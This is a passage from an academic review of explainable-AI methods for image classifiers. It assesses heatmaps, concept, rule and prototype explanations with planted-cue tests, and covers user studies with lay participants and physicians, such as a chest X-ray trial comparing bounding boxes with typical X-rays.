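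Each heatmap from the highlighting methods was compared with an ideal one that marks only the cue. The similarity measure is close to 0 for unrelated images and exactly 1 for identical ones. The table gives the average similarity for dog photographs with a tag.

| Highlighting method | Network that relies on the tag | Network that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
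| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps resembled the ideal one about as closely when the network ignored the tag as when it relied on it, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network used it. Some of the resemblance may come from empty areas, since the score also rises when two maps are blank in the same places. The methods separated the two networks better on the hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.67 against 0.46. None of the methods reliably handled the blur.

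An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where there is no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared the heatmaps of defective and sound networks on such images and concluded that the heatmaps would not alert her. Their results are slightly more favorable to the heatmaps than that conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, the similarity in the tag experiments was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they describe as weak, so the heatmaps did differ. But the engineer has no sound network to compare with, and a different heatmap doesn't tell her what is wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes, more optimistically, that some of them may be effective.

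TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it missed the blur. When the cue was not on the list of concepts, the scores for the other concepts looked much the same for defective and sound networks. The ranking of training images also worked only for someone who already knew to choose an image with the cue in it. So highlights, named concepts and examples all depended on the user already knowing which cue to look for, and a more expressive form did not remove this weakness.

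How a network was trained can affect its heatmaps, so results from specially built networks may not carry over to a hospital's own. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, trained the same kinds of network in different ways. Training against small malicious changes to the images made the heatmaps sparser, but they could also change while the prediction stayed the same. On a set of clothing pictures, the paper's measure of this instability rose from 11.03 to 13.12 for plain gradients. Smoothing the network's feature maps lowered it to 11.77.

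### Heatmaps with named parts

Recent methods try to add named concepts to heatmaps, which lacked them in CLEVR-Hans. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) splits a heatmap into concepts such as "yellow beak". A language model proposes attributes for each class, and a segmentation program looks for them in the images. ConEx keeps the attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and together cover enough of the object.

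For each concept, ConEx averages the network's internal activations over image segments that show it and subtracts the average over segments that show other concepts. The result is a direction that represents the concept. ConEx uses this direction to map where the concept occurs in a new image, and multiplies the map by the relevance from layer-wise relevance propagation. It therefore marks a place only if the concept is present there and the network used it. ConEx then blanks out each concept and weights its map by how much the probability of the class drops.

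One test uses FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds assembled from separate parts. Because a program can remove a beak or a tail cleanly, researchers can measure how much each part matters to the network and compare the result with the explanation. ConEx scored 0.78 for covering all the important parts, 0.64 for covering only important ones, and 0.92 for telling classes apart. The best competing scores were 0.76, 0.61 and 0.88.

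ConEx's lead is consistent but small, and it had an advantage in this test. Elisha and colleagues gave it the list of bird parts as its concepts, so its vocabulary matched the ground truth from the start. With its usual vocabulary, it would probably do poorly on the engineer's problem. A language model asked to describe an arthritic knee is unlikely to mention a hospital tag, and the requirement that concepts cover the object makes background features less likely to be chosen.

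### Rules that match a network's labels

Finzel and colleagues produced surrogate rules with CoReX, their system for learning relations between the concepts in a network. The rules gave the same label as the network between 98.6% and 100% of the time on all their data sets. They learned separate rules for the training and test images, so these figures appear to measure agreement on images that the rules had already been fitted to.

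They also checked whether the network needs the concepts in the rules. They first switched off the filters for concepts that had little relevance, and then also those for the concepts in the rules. If the rules describe the network correctly, the second step should lower its F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

The clearest result came from a data set called Picasso, where every picture shows eyes, a nose and a mouth, but in one class a program has shuffled their positions. Only the arrangement separates the classes, so the true reason must be how the features are positioned relative to each other. Removing the concepts used in the rules lowered the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.30 on the training images and to 0.67 on the test images, which shows that the network depended on these concepts. The experiment didn't remove relations,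 so the evidence that the arrangement mattered comes from the design of the data set.

The outcome was quite different for a network that classified small images of colon tissue as tumour or healthy. The rules matched the network's labels on 100% of the training images and 99.8% of the test images. But switching off the six or seven concepts in the rules lowered the network's F1 score only from 0.9873 to 0.9872 on the training images, and left it at 0.9367 on the test images. The network may have used other evidence when these concepts were switched off, or it may never have needed them. Finzel and colleagues consider their results as a whole strong support for the rules. The tissue results seem to better support a more modest conclusion, that a rule can predict a network's labels almost perfectly without including any concept the network depends on.

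In another example from Finzel and colleagues, which used face photographs, one of the learned rules relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. When they forbade it, Aleph found new rules that matched the network just as well on every picture except that outlier. Agreement with the network's decisions therefore can't by itself show which set of rules gives the network's reasons.

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts. For instance, a bee is a green metallic sweat bee if it has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body or dense hair on its hind legs. The system, FLUENT, trains a separate detector for each concept. It scores every rule by how well it fits the detectors' outputs and the classifier's label, allowing for how often each of them is wrong. It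 highlights where in the picture the required concepts appear. Absent concepts can't be highlighted, so for concepts that the rule excludes, FLUENT sensibly shows another picture that has them.

On artificial images with 16 concepts and six rules, FLUENT chose the rule that was true of the image in up to 96.7% of cases, depending on the network. But one network labelled only 39.0% of the images correctly, while the label implied by FLUENT's rule was correct for 85.3%. Where the two labels differ, as they often do, the rule can't have been the network's reason. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen rule does not reconstruct how the classifier decides.

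The advantage disappeared with photographs of bees, where the rule's label was less accurate than the classifier's for all 12 networks, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. These figures may understate the gap, because the images used to estimate the detectors' error rates included all the test images. A rule that is true of the bee may be enough for a student who wants to learn about bees, but it could badly mislead a developer looking for a fault in the classifier.

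### Prototypes and a different sense of "similar"

Chen and colleagues warn that prototypes chosen after training do not always give faithful explanations. ProtoPNet is meant to avoid this problem by using its prototypes in the decision. Even so, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), people can follow ProtoPNet's reasoning only if the network rates two patches as similar exactly when a person would. They showed that the network can rate patches as similar when they look different to a person, and as different when they look similar.

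Researchers took bird photographs in which ProtoPNet matched a prototype of a head to the bird's head. To move the match, they changed the pixel values by at most 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. In their examples, ProtoPNet then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity than before. It still classified the altered photographs correctly, so a user could not have detected the problem from the label or the picture.

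Such noise doesn't arise by accident, but the second experiment is close to ordinary practice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if images come from different sources. ProtoPNet then found strong, sensible-looking matches in compressed test photographs. When they gave it the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The scores depended partly on the compression, and the matching bird parts on the screen did not show this. A colon classifier could learn to rely on a hospital's stain or scanner in the same way and still display a reasonable patch of tumour beside fat.

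Hoffmann and colleagues report that varied training images and training against malicious noise make ProtoPNet more robust but somewhat less accurate.

Prototypes chosen after training can at least be checked directly. Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) did this for ordinary image classifiers in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*. For each of 1,000 classes, they extracted six typical image patches, joined them into one picture, and fed it to the network. With patches from the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, the network predicted the expected class for 94.1% of the classes, compared with 56.3% for patches from an earlier layer.

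Patches cut from pictures of basketballs may simply look like basketballs, so Herdt and Otero Baguer repeated the test using only patches from images that the network had assigned to other classes. In one case, pieces of images labelled as a balloon, a racket, two volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball together produced the label "basketball". This version worked for 71.0% of the classes with the last layer and 30.0% with the earlier one.

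The explanation for Alaskan malamutes did badly on this test. The network gave its patches a probability of only 0.14 for that breed and a higher one for "Eskimo dog". When the method instead looked for patches that separate malamutes from Siberian huskies, the probability of "malamute" rose to 0.50. The contrast made the explanation more specific, much as a near miss should. Herdt and Otero Baguer note that they have no ground truth, because they don't know which features the networks use. A successful test shows that the patches are enough to produce the label, but the network may normally rely on something else.

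### Free text and access to the reasons

A planted cue could also test free-text explanations. Researchers would train a classifier to rely on a stain in the scans, ask a language model to explain the classifier's decisions, and count how often the explanations mention the stain. A language model that sees only the scan and the label could mention the stain only by guessing that the classifier relied on it.

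Unlike a separate network that explains another's decisions, a language model that explains its own answer has information about its reasons at least somewhere in the same network. In October 2025, interpretability researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported evidence in their *Transformer Circuits Thread* that language models can introspect on their internal states. This makes accurate self-explanation more plausible, but it doesn't establish that any particular explanation is accurate. It also doesn't help a pathologist whose scan one network labelled and another explained.

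### When people see the explanations

An explanation can identify the planted cue and still fail to help its reader. Adebayo and colleagues showed this with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants looked at a dog breed classifier and rated whether they would recommend using it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some of them about possible planted cues.

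Among the informed participants, only those with TCAV rejected the defective classifier, giving it a median rating of 2. Those with SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a 3, even though SmoothGrad had located the tag in dog photographs fairly well. Those with no explanation gave it a 4. Among the uninformed, no group clearly rejected it. The heatmaps had some effect, since uninformed participants who saw them rated the sound classifier 4 and the defective one 3. Participants who saw influential training images gave both classifiers a 3.

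Finzel and colleagues asked four people with experience in ornithology or birding to rank explanations of bird classifications by usefulness. They ranked both heatmaps combined with rules and official species descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone. The raters' agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In the ConEx study, 58 participants saw a highlighted concept and had to pick which of five sets of example images matched it. They succeeded 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two older methods. Neither study required participants to predict a classifier's next decision or notice when it was wrong.

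## Experiments with lay participants

Some experiments ask participants to rank explanations or match them to pictures, which doesn't show whether the explanations help anyone. More demanding experiments test whether explanations help people catch more of a classifier's mistakes, make better decisions, or get better at the task themselves. Researchers usually run these experiments online with lay people, who are experts in neither AI nor the subject. Lay people are easy to recruit in large numbers, but findings from them may not hold for physicians.

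### Heatmaps against similar pictures

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Each participant judged 30 photographs. For each one, they saw the classifier's label and confidence, a short definition of the class and three random training images of it. About half of the participants worked with ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 mostly familiar categories, and the rest with photographs of 120 breeds of dog.

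One group got no further help. Each of the other groups saw one of these aids throughout:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from Extremal Perturbation (EP), which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class its highest score
- a "salient object" heatmap from a separate program, which marks the main object in the picture and takes no account of the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph, as measured in the network's last convolutional layer

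| Aid | Correct answers, ImageNet | Correct answers, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown the nearest images did best. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of how such images help. The classifier had labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, but the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked. The three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly in how much they helped people, even though the salient-object program ignores the classifier and marks only where the animal is.

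On dog breeds, people judged the classifier's labels significantly less accurately with the nearest images or EP than with confidence alone. But two thirds of the photographs in the pool had a wrong label, and half of those were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on unaltered photographs, with right and wrong labels as common as they are in practice. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence, without human judgment, was 81.1% accurate on dogs. People with the nearest images reached 82.9%, more than any other group.

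The same aid was therefore among the worst on one mix of dog photographs and the best on another. A likely reason is that most explanations made people accept more labels, which lowers accuracy when most labels are wrong and raises it when most are right. Anyone comparing two forms of explanation should check how often the AI in the study was wrong, because this can determine which form performs better.

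Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The six shown nearest images got 76.7% right, and the five shown Grad-CAM got 68.0%. The groups are tiny, but the results give no sign that technical knowledge makes heatmaps more useful. Nguyen and colleagues also checked three common automatic scores for heatmaps, which are higher when a map marks the same area as a human annotator. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22, so developers who improve a heatmap's score may not be helping its users.

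*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two heatmap methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, on nearly 1,000 participants. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap shows the evidence it actually uses. ProtoTree is a decision tree in which each step checks whether a certain prototype is present in the image.

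In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the second task, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. Kim and colleagues left out the class names so that participants had to use the explanations rather than what they already knew about birds. Accuracy on this task was as low as 40%, compared with 25% for guessing.

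The prototype explanations needed heavy editing before lay people could use them. Kim and colleagues kept mainly the matched pairs of image regions from ProtoPNet's explanations. The ProtoTree model has 511 decision nodes, and a single classification takes up to ten steps, so participants made only the last two decisions themselves. The results therefore apply to a simplified version of each method. The complete explanations convey more but would probably have served these participants worse.

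Participants also rated how similar the matched regions looked. Their ratings often differed from the model's, confirming a mismatch that Hoffmann and colleagues had shown with altered photographs.

### Liking an explanation and benefiting from it

Participants in Kim and colleagues' study liked having explanations, even though they could not reliably use them to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% to 10.9% more accurate before they would give explanations up, so a survey of preferences alone would have made the explanations look successful.

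Zana Buçinca and colleagues had warned in 2020 against relying on such surveys. Their experiments used an AI that judged the fat content of meals and gave its reasons either as rules or as examples. In one version, participants did a proxy task, predicting what the AI would decide. In another, they made the decision themselves with the AI's help. Neither the proxy task results nor how much people trusted or liked an explanation predicted how well they made decisions with it.

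Predicting the AI's decision is a common test of understanding. It shows whether an explanation conveys the model's behaviour, which a developer may want to know. But a user who can predict that the AI will stage a scan as pT3 may still not know whether that stage is correct.

In 2021 Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared rules with examples as explanations of advice on managing diabetes. The rules slightly improved people's understanding of the system, and did more for it than the examples. Neither led to better decisions than no explanation, and both seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

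### Rules that teach and rules that harm

Donald Michie's stricter test from 1988 requires a learned rule to make people better at the task than studying the training data would. Stephen Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues applied this test in 2018 to rules from inductive logic programming. Participants could not learn a relational concept from examples alone, but they could apply it correctly after reading the rule the program had learned. This suggests that people can easily use some concepts that they find hard to discover.

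In 2021, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether learned rules could also harm people's performance in simple two-player games. Some rules made people play significantly better than those who had practised without help, while others made them play significantly worse. Schmid also co-wrote this second study, so the evidence of harm comes from researchers who favour rules.

Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" with two limits to separate the helpful rules from the harmful ones. First, the rule must be simple enough to learn. A more complex rule has more possible meanings for the reader to choose from, and when there are too many, people fail to learn it properly. Second, applying the rule must take less mental effort than solving the problem in the obvious way without it.

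Noughts and crosses can illustrate both limits. To see whether she can win at once, a player only has to look at the eight lines on the board. A rule to inspect those same lines saves no effort, so it fails the second limit. Finding a win two moves ahead is harder. With six free squares, there are 6 · 5 · 4 = 120 sequences of her move, a reply and her next move. The rule "take a square that gives you two open lines with two marks each" replaces this search with a check of six squares. This saves a lot of effort, and the rule is short enough to learn. A version that spelled out every possible position of the marks would save as much effort in principle, but nobody would learn it.

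The first limit helps explain how a correct rule can do harm. A reader may misunderstand the rule and use her garbled version instead of her own strategy, which was at least adequate. In the colon example, the rule "tumour touches fat" should fall well inside the window, but the version that lists every pair of patches falls outside it.

The window is easier to apply after an experiment than before one, because how complex a rule a person can learn depends on the person, and probably on the time available and how familiar the terms are. A rule that is easy for a pathologist may be too complex for a patient. Still, the window adds to Finzel's axis of expressiveness a point beyond which saying more makes people perform worse.

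### Technique and format

A study that compares a heatmap with a written rule changes two things at once, the kind of reason it gives and the channel. Delaunay (2024), in *Explainability for Machine Learning Models*, varied them separately. The 280 participants estimated either people's risk of obesity or defendants' risk of reoffending. They saw one of three techniques:

- a feature attribution
- a rule
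- a counterfactual, which states a small change to the input that would change the prediction

Each technique came as text or as a graphic, and a control group saw only the AI's prediction. That made seven groups of 20 people for each topic.

For each of four cases, participants made an estimate, saw the AI's prediction and any explanation, and ticked the features they thought the AI had used. They could then revise their estimate. Delaunay scored the ticks by precision, the share of ticked features that were named in the explanation, and recall, the share of named features that the participant ticked. For example, if family history and exercise are named in the explanation and a participant ticks both of them and age, precision is 2/3 and recall is 1.

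Rules gave the highest precision on obesity, with a median of 0.9. The median was above 0.5 for feature attributions and about 0.3 for counterfactuals, which did no better than the control group. Explanation technique had a significant effect on precision for both topics.

Counterfactuals may have scored low partly because of the measure. In one of Delaunay's cases, the attribution named five features, the rule three and the counterfactual two. Someone who ticks five features can score at most 2/5 with the counterfactual but up to 1 with the attribution. But list length cannot explain why rules beat attributions, since the attribution had the longer list. A more serious limitation is that participants only had to recognise which features the explanation mentioned. This is less demanding than even Buçinca's proxy task, because they did not have to predict anything.

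Format also mattered, but its effect mostly depended on the technique. In the obesity task, text helped people identify more of the features in rules and attributions, while graphics helped them identify more of those in counterfactuals. Graphics also made people more confident in their revised estimates. These effects did not appear in the reoffending task.

How well people felt they understood the model did not correlate with their precision or recall. Some members of the control group commented on the good and bad points of "the explanation", though they had not received one. In the obesity task, people with counterfactuals or no explanation were more inclined to adopt the AI's prediction than people with rules or attributions. Delaunay concludes that explanations increase both comprehension and trust, but the obesity result suggests that rules and attributions made people more reluctant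 to follow the AI, and the trust questionnaire showed no differences between the groups. The measure of adoption counts every switch to the AI's prediction, right or wrong, so it can't show whether that reluctance was wise.

### Simpler sums or plainer words

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, began with a hypothesis about content. They explained QCancer, a British algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, with SHAP and with a simpler attribution method called Occlusion-1. For feature i, Occlusion-1 computes

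eᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

Here f(x) is the predicted risk, and the baseline is a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. One fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker who has difficulty swallowing, has a predicted risk of 31.9%. If she had no difficulty swallowing and everything else stayed the same, her predicted risk would fall by 30.8 percentage points, to about 1%. SHAP's averages over combinations of features are harder to put into words.

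The simpler method can also mislead readers. The six effects listed for this patient add up to about 108 points, more than three times her total risk, because the symptoms and risk factors reinforce one another and removing any one of them removes much of the risk. A reader who takes the effects as shares of the risk would badly misunderstand them.

Ninety-four members of the public and 69 medical students saw a SHAP chart and an Occlusion-1 explanation, which was either a chart or a text. They rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

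| Explanation | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Occlusion-1, chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
| Occlusion-1, text | 6.55 | 6.73 |

Rago and colleagues had expected people to find Occlusion-1 clearer than SHAP because it is simpler. Its two versions together did get higher ratings than SHAP, but when the researchers compared the versions separately, only the text version was rated significantly higher than the SHAP chart. They conclude that a preference for text may account for the whole difference.

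This fits the public well, since they rated the two charts about equally, but it fits the students less well, since they rated both versions of Occlusion-1 about equally and above SHAP. The students also rated the Occlusion-1 chart above the SHAP chart for trust, while the text had no significant lead. The experiment had no SHAP explanation in words because Rago and colleagues couldn't find a way to write one that was both faithful and understandable, so we can't tell whether the public liked text in general or text about Occlusion-1 in particular.

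The ratings are weak evidence of actual understanding. When participants chose among four descriptions of what the percentages meant, only the medical students did reliably better than chance, and only with Occlusion-1. Their probability of choosing the correct one was about 39%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Maxwell Szymanski and colleagues found a different preference in 2021, when they compared visual and textual explanations for lay users and experts. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed significantly worse with them. A hybrid of pictures and text improved their understanding compared with pictures alone and was no harder to use. This gives some support to the high position Finzel gives combinations, but it doesn't show whether text alone would have done as well.

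Format mattered in both studies, but lay people liked different formats in each. Some visual explanations may also be much easier to read than others. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, compared three ways of drawing the same SHAP values for house prices. A bar chart gives each feature a bar. A waterfall plot places the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for a given house, which shows directly that the effects add up. A force plot sets positive and negative effects against each other along a line.

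The first experiment had 267 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They answered nine questions about each of two plots, covering which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and the combined effect of two features. Collaris and colleagues expected the more informative plots to do better, especially on combined effects. In answers about the first plot each person saw, the waterfall plot did no better than the bar chart on any type of question. It had a slight lead on some questions when people saw it second, after practice with another plot.

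Participants answered fewer questions correctly with the force plot than with the bar chart. The fitted statistical model estimates that a typical participant would answer about 77% of the easiest questions correctly with the force plot and 87% with the bar chart. A second experiment with 279 people and redesigned plots produced similar results overall, though the force plot's disadvantage was less clear. Visual skills made no substantial difference. People who knew more about AI found the plots more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

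Explanations can also be spoken. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 38 people play a cooperative cooking game with an AI partner that told them in text or speech what it was doing. Neither text nor speech significantly improved the team's performance, though the sample was small. Speech made people feel less of a bond with their partner, perhaps because a voice led them to expect a kind of teamwork that the AI could not provide.

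### What readers add

The logical analysis of highlights and rules does not show how often readers infer more than an explanation states. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 200 lay people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Participants were given the scenario of a home health system that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. The study used a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to compute a probability. Both models are simple enough for researchers to know that each explanation is correct.

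Each participant saw four explanations, each for a different disease and person:

- feature importance, a bar chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall
- a decision surface, a coloured map of how the prediction changes with two of the measurements while the others stay fixed
- a counterfactual in words
- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights

For every explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them as true or false. For example, the bar chart shows that BMI matters, but not whether a higher BMI raises or lowers the predicted risk. The correct response to "increasing one's BMI and Insulin would increase the predicted risk" is therefore "cannot infer".

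On statements that the explanation settled, participants were right 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with feature importance, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on statements that the explanation left open. The counterfactual had the best result, 39%, not far above the 33% expected from random guessing. The other three were significantly lower.

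The two explanations that people understood best also led many of them to unsupported conclusions. Among participants shown feature importance, those who made this mistake were more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Xuan and colleagues suggest that easy explanations make people less alert to what is missing. The BMI example supports this, since most people already believe that a higher BMI is unhealthy and may not notice that the chart doesn't show this. A pathologist who infers contact from a heatmap makes the same kind of mistake.

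The comparison of the four explanations is less certain than the overall result. Each explanation needed its own statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. It is also harder to say what cannot be inferred when people can see the whole model. Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like admitting defeat. Even so, the failure was too widespread for one badly chosen statement to explain it.

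Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose adding a second explanation to correct the misunderstanding that the first is likely to cause, because few people would read a long list of everything an explanation omits. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of a heart attack, and the attribution gives the most weight to cholesterol. The patient may conclude that lowering her cholesterol would be enough. A counterfactual could show her that the prediction would change if she lowered her blood pressure and exercised more. On its own, the counterfactual might suggest that blood pressure and exercise are the most important factors, but the attribution shows that cholesterol is.

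The proposal sets four requirements for the second explanation. It should add something new, differ in how general or detailed it is, avoid repetition, and share enough with the first for people to connect them. The amount of new information is

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where H(Y) is the intelligible information in the second explanation and I(X; Y) is the part it shares with the first. If the second explanation conveyed six facts and two of them were already in the first, the gain would be four. The highest possible gain is not ideal, because two explanations with nothing in common may confuse people. A counterfactual about one patient and a chart of what matters across all patients are an example of such a mismatch.

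The formula is precise, but there is no agreed way to put numbers on its quantities, which is also the difficulty with Finzel's axis. Information could depend on the number of features, the length of the text or the number of new concepts, and it grows more slowly as an explanation gets harder to take in. Under the proposal, rules and counterfactuals are also largely redundant as a pair, but the Bamberg group's use of near misses alongside rules suggests they are not.

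The proposal reports no experiment with users. Szymanski's hybrid is encouraging, but it combined two formats, whereas this proposal combines two kinds of information. The proposal also assumes that people will read a second explanation with some care.

### Explanations that nobody reads

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found by accident that people may take little care. Their participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first on their own and then after seeing the AI's suggestion. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each, of which the AI got 11 right. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw which data had influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlights in the table, a bar chart or a text.

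To identify careless participants, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation that told readers to choose the obviously wrong answer. 87% of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check missed this instruction. In 44.8% of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion and explanation together.

Spillner and colleagues first thought they would have to discard the data. But participants who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took their time, so most people do not seem to have been clicking at random. The hidden instruction was also in an easy case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice. People spent only about half as long on a suggestion when it matched their own view, apparently because they saw little reason to study an explanation for something they already believed. This could be a problem in practice,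 since a person and an AI can agree and both be wrong.

The AI's help raised participants' accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what the AI would have achieved alone. When the AI's answer differed from a participant's first choice, the participant switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong.

Text was the most persuasive format. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with a bar chart, though both estimates are very uncertain. Highlights had no significant effect. Text convinced people without experience of AI but didn't help them notice errors. They switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and in 73.3% of the cases where it was wrong. People with experience of AI did somewhat better with text, switching in 51.1% of the cases where the AI was right and 36.9% of the cases where it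 was wrong.

The comparison of formats is flawed because the groups used different systems. The groups with highlights and with no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers had fixed the AI's suggestions in advance and worked out suitable explanations afterwards. The groups with text and bar charts took part in a second round with a real model and SHAP values. Some of the difference between highlights and text may therefore come from the systems. This problem doesn't affect the contrast within the text group, because everyone in it used the same system.

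These results also affect how to interpret the other experiments. Delaunay, Xuan and Rago asked participants questions about the explanations, so their results show what people can learn from an explanation when they have to read it. Outside an experiment, a lay user may notice only that there is an explanation and that it looks thorough.

### Expressiveness and performance

There is some evidence that more expressive explanations improve comprehension, which would favor rules over highlights, and combinations of rules and pictures over rules alone. Participants understood more with rules than with attributions in Delaunay's study, and more with rules than with examples in van der Waa's. In Szymanski's study, they understood more with a hybrid explanation than with pictures alone. These advantages largely disappear when researchers measure decisions, as van der Waa found.

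Other results do not fit the order. The waterfall plot conveys more than the bar chart but was no clearer at first sight. People did worse with Ai's more complex rules than with no rule. Text and highlights can be equally expressive, since they can present the same attributions, yet people may react to them very differently. Similar pictures worked better than heatmaps for everyday objects, but this result can't support or undermine the order until prototypes have an agreed place in it.

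So more expressive forms of explanation do not generally lead to better performance. But most of these experiments gave the more expressive forms little chance to help, because the reasons involved were mostly single features, such as a patient's age or the look of a bird or dog. A form that can express a relation such as "touches" has no advantage when nothing depends on contact. The concepts in Muggleton's study did depend on relations, and the rule enabled people to do something they had been unable to learn from examples. Ai's results suggest that even then, a rule helps only if it is short enough to learn and saves people effort when they use it.

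## Experiments with physicians

Unlike most lay participants, physicians can check an explanation against their medical knowledge. A radiologist who sees a box around healthy lung can ask why the AI treated it as evidence of pneumonia. Finzel expects highlighting to be enough for such experts, at least in clear cases, while Schmid and Wrede think experts demand more expressive explanations. Trials with physicians are relevant to both views, although most use chest X-rays or photographs of skin instead of tissue scans.

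### Boxes against typical X-rays

*Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a summary from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2024 trial that compared a highlight directly with a prototype. Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues recruited 220 physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and 88 worked in internal or emergency medicine. The physicians each diagnosed eight chest X-rays. For each one, they read a short note about the patient, looked at the X-ray, and then saw a suggestion from an AI assistant called ChestAId, which they could accept, change or reject. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong.

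Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the suggestion. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own, with a note that ChestAId had found the two similar. The researchers randomly assigned each physician one form of explanation for the whole experiment.

| Explanation | Correct diagnoses when the AI was right | Correct diagnoses when the AI was wrong |
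|---|---|---|
| Box | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The box's advantage when the AI was right was statistically significant. The difference when the AI was wrong was not, but the trial may have included too few wrong suggestions to detect a real difference.

For a physician who sees six right suggestions and two wrong ones, the expected accuracy is

box: (6/8) · 92.8% + (2/8) · 23.6% ≈ 75.5%

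typical X-ray: (6/8) · 85.3% + (2/8) · 26.1% ≈ 70.5%

The AI was right 75% of the time, so physicians with boxes did about as well as if they had accepted every suggestion, and physicians with typical X-rays did worse. If p is the share of suggestions that are right, physicians with boxes are more accurate than those with typical X-rays by 7.5p − 2.5(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive whenever p is above 0.25. Any AI a hospital would use is right more often than that, so boxes give higher average accuracy. But this calculation counts all mistakes equally, and missing a collapsed lung is worse than a false alarm about pneumonia.

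The advantage of boxes over typical X-rays varied between cases. When ChestAId correctly suggested a broken rib, 64% of physicians with a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those with a typical X-ray. For one of the two collapsed lungs, 97% of each group got it right. The box probably helped more with the rib because a fracture takes up very little of the image. The box shows where the fracture is, while a physician given a typical X-ray sees another patient's fracture and still has to find this patient's.

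The benefit of boxes also depended on the physician's expertise and on ChestAId's stated confidence, which ranged from 65% to 94% across suggestions. When the AI was right, physicians from internal and emergency medicine did better with boxes than with typical X-rays only if the confidence was 80% or more. Their odds of a correct diagnosis were then about five times as high. Radiologists did better with boxes only if the confidence was below 80%, and their odds were then about three times as high.

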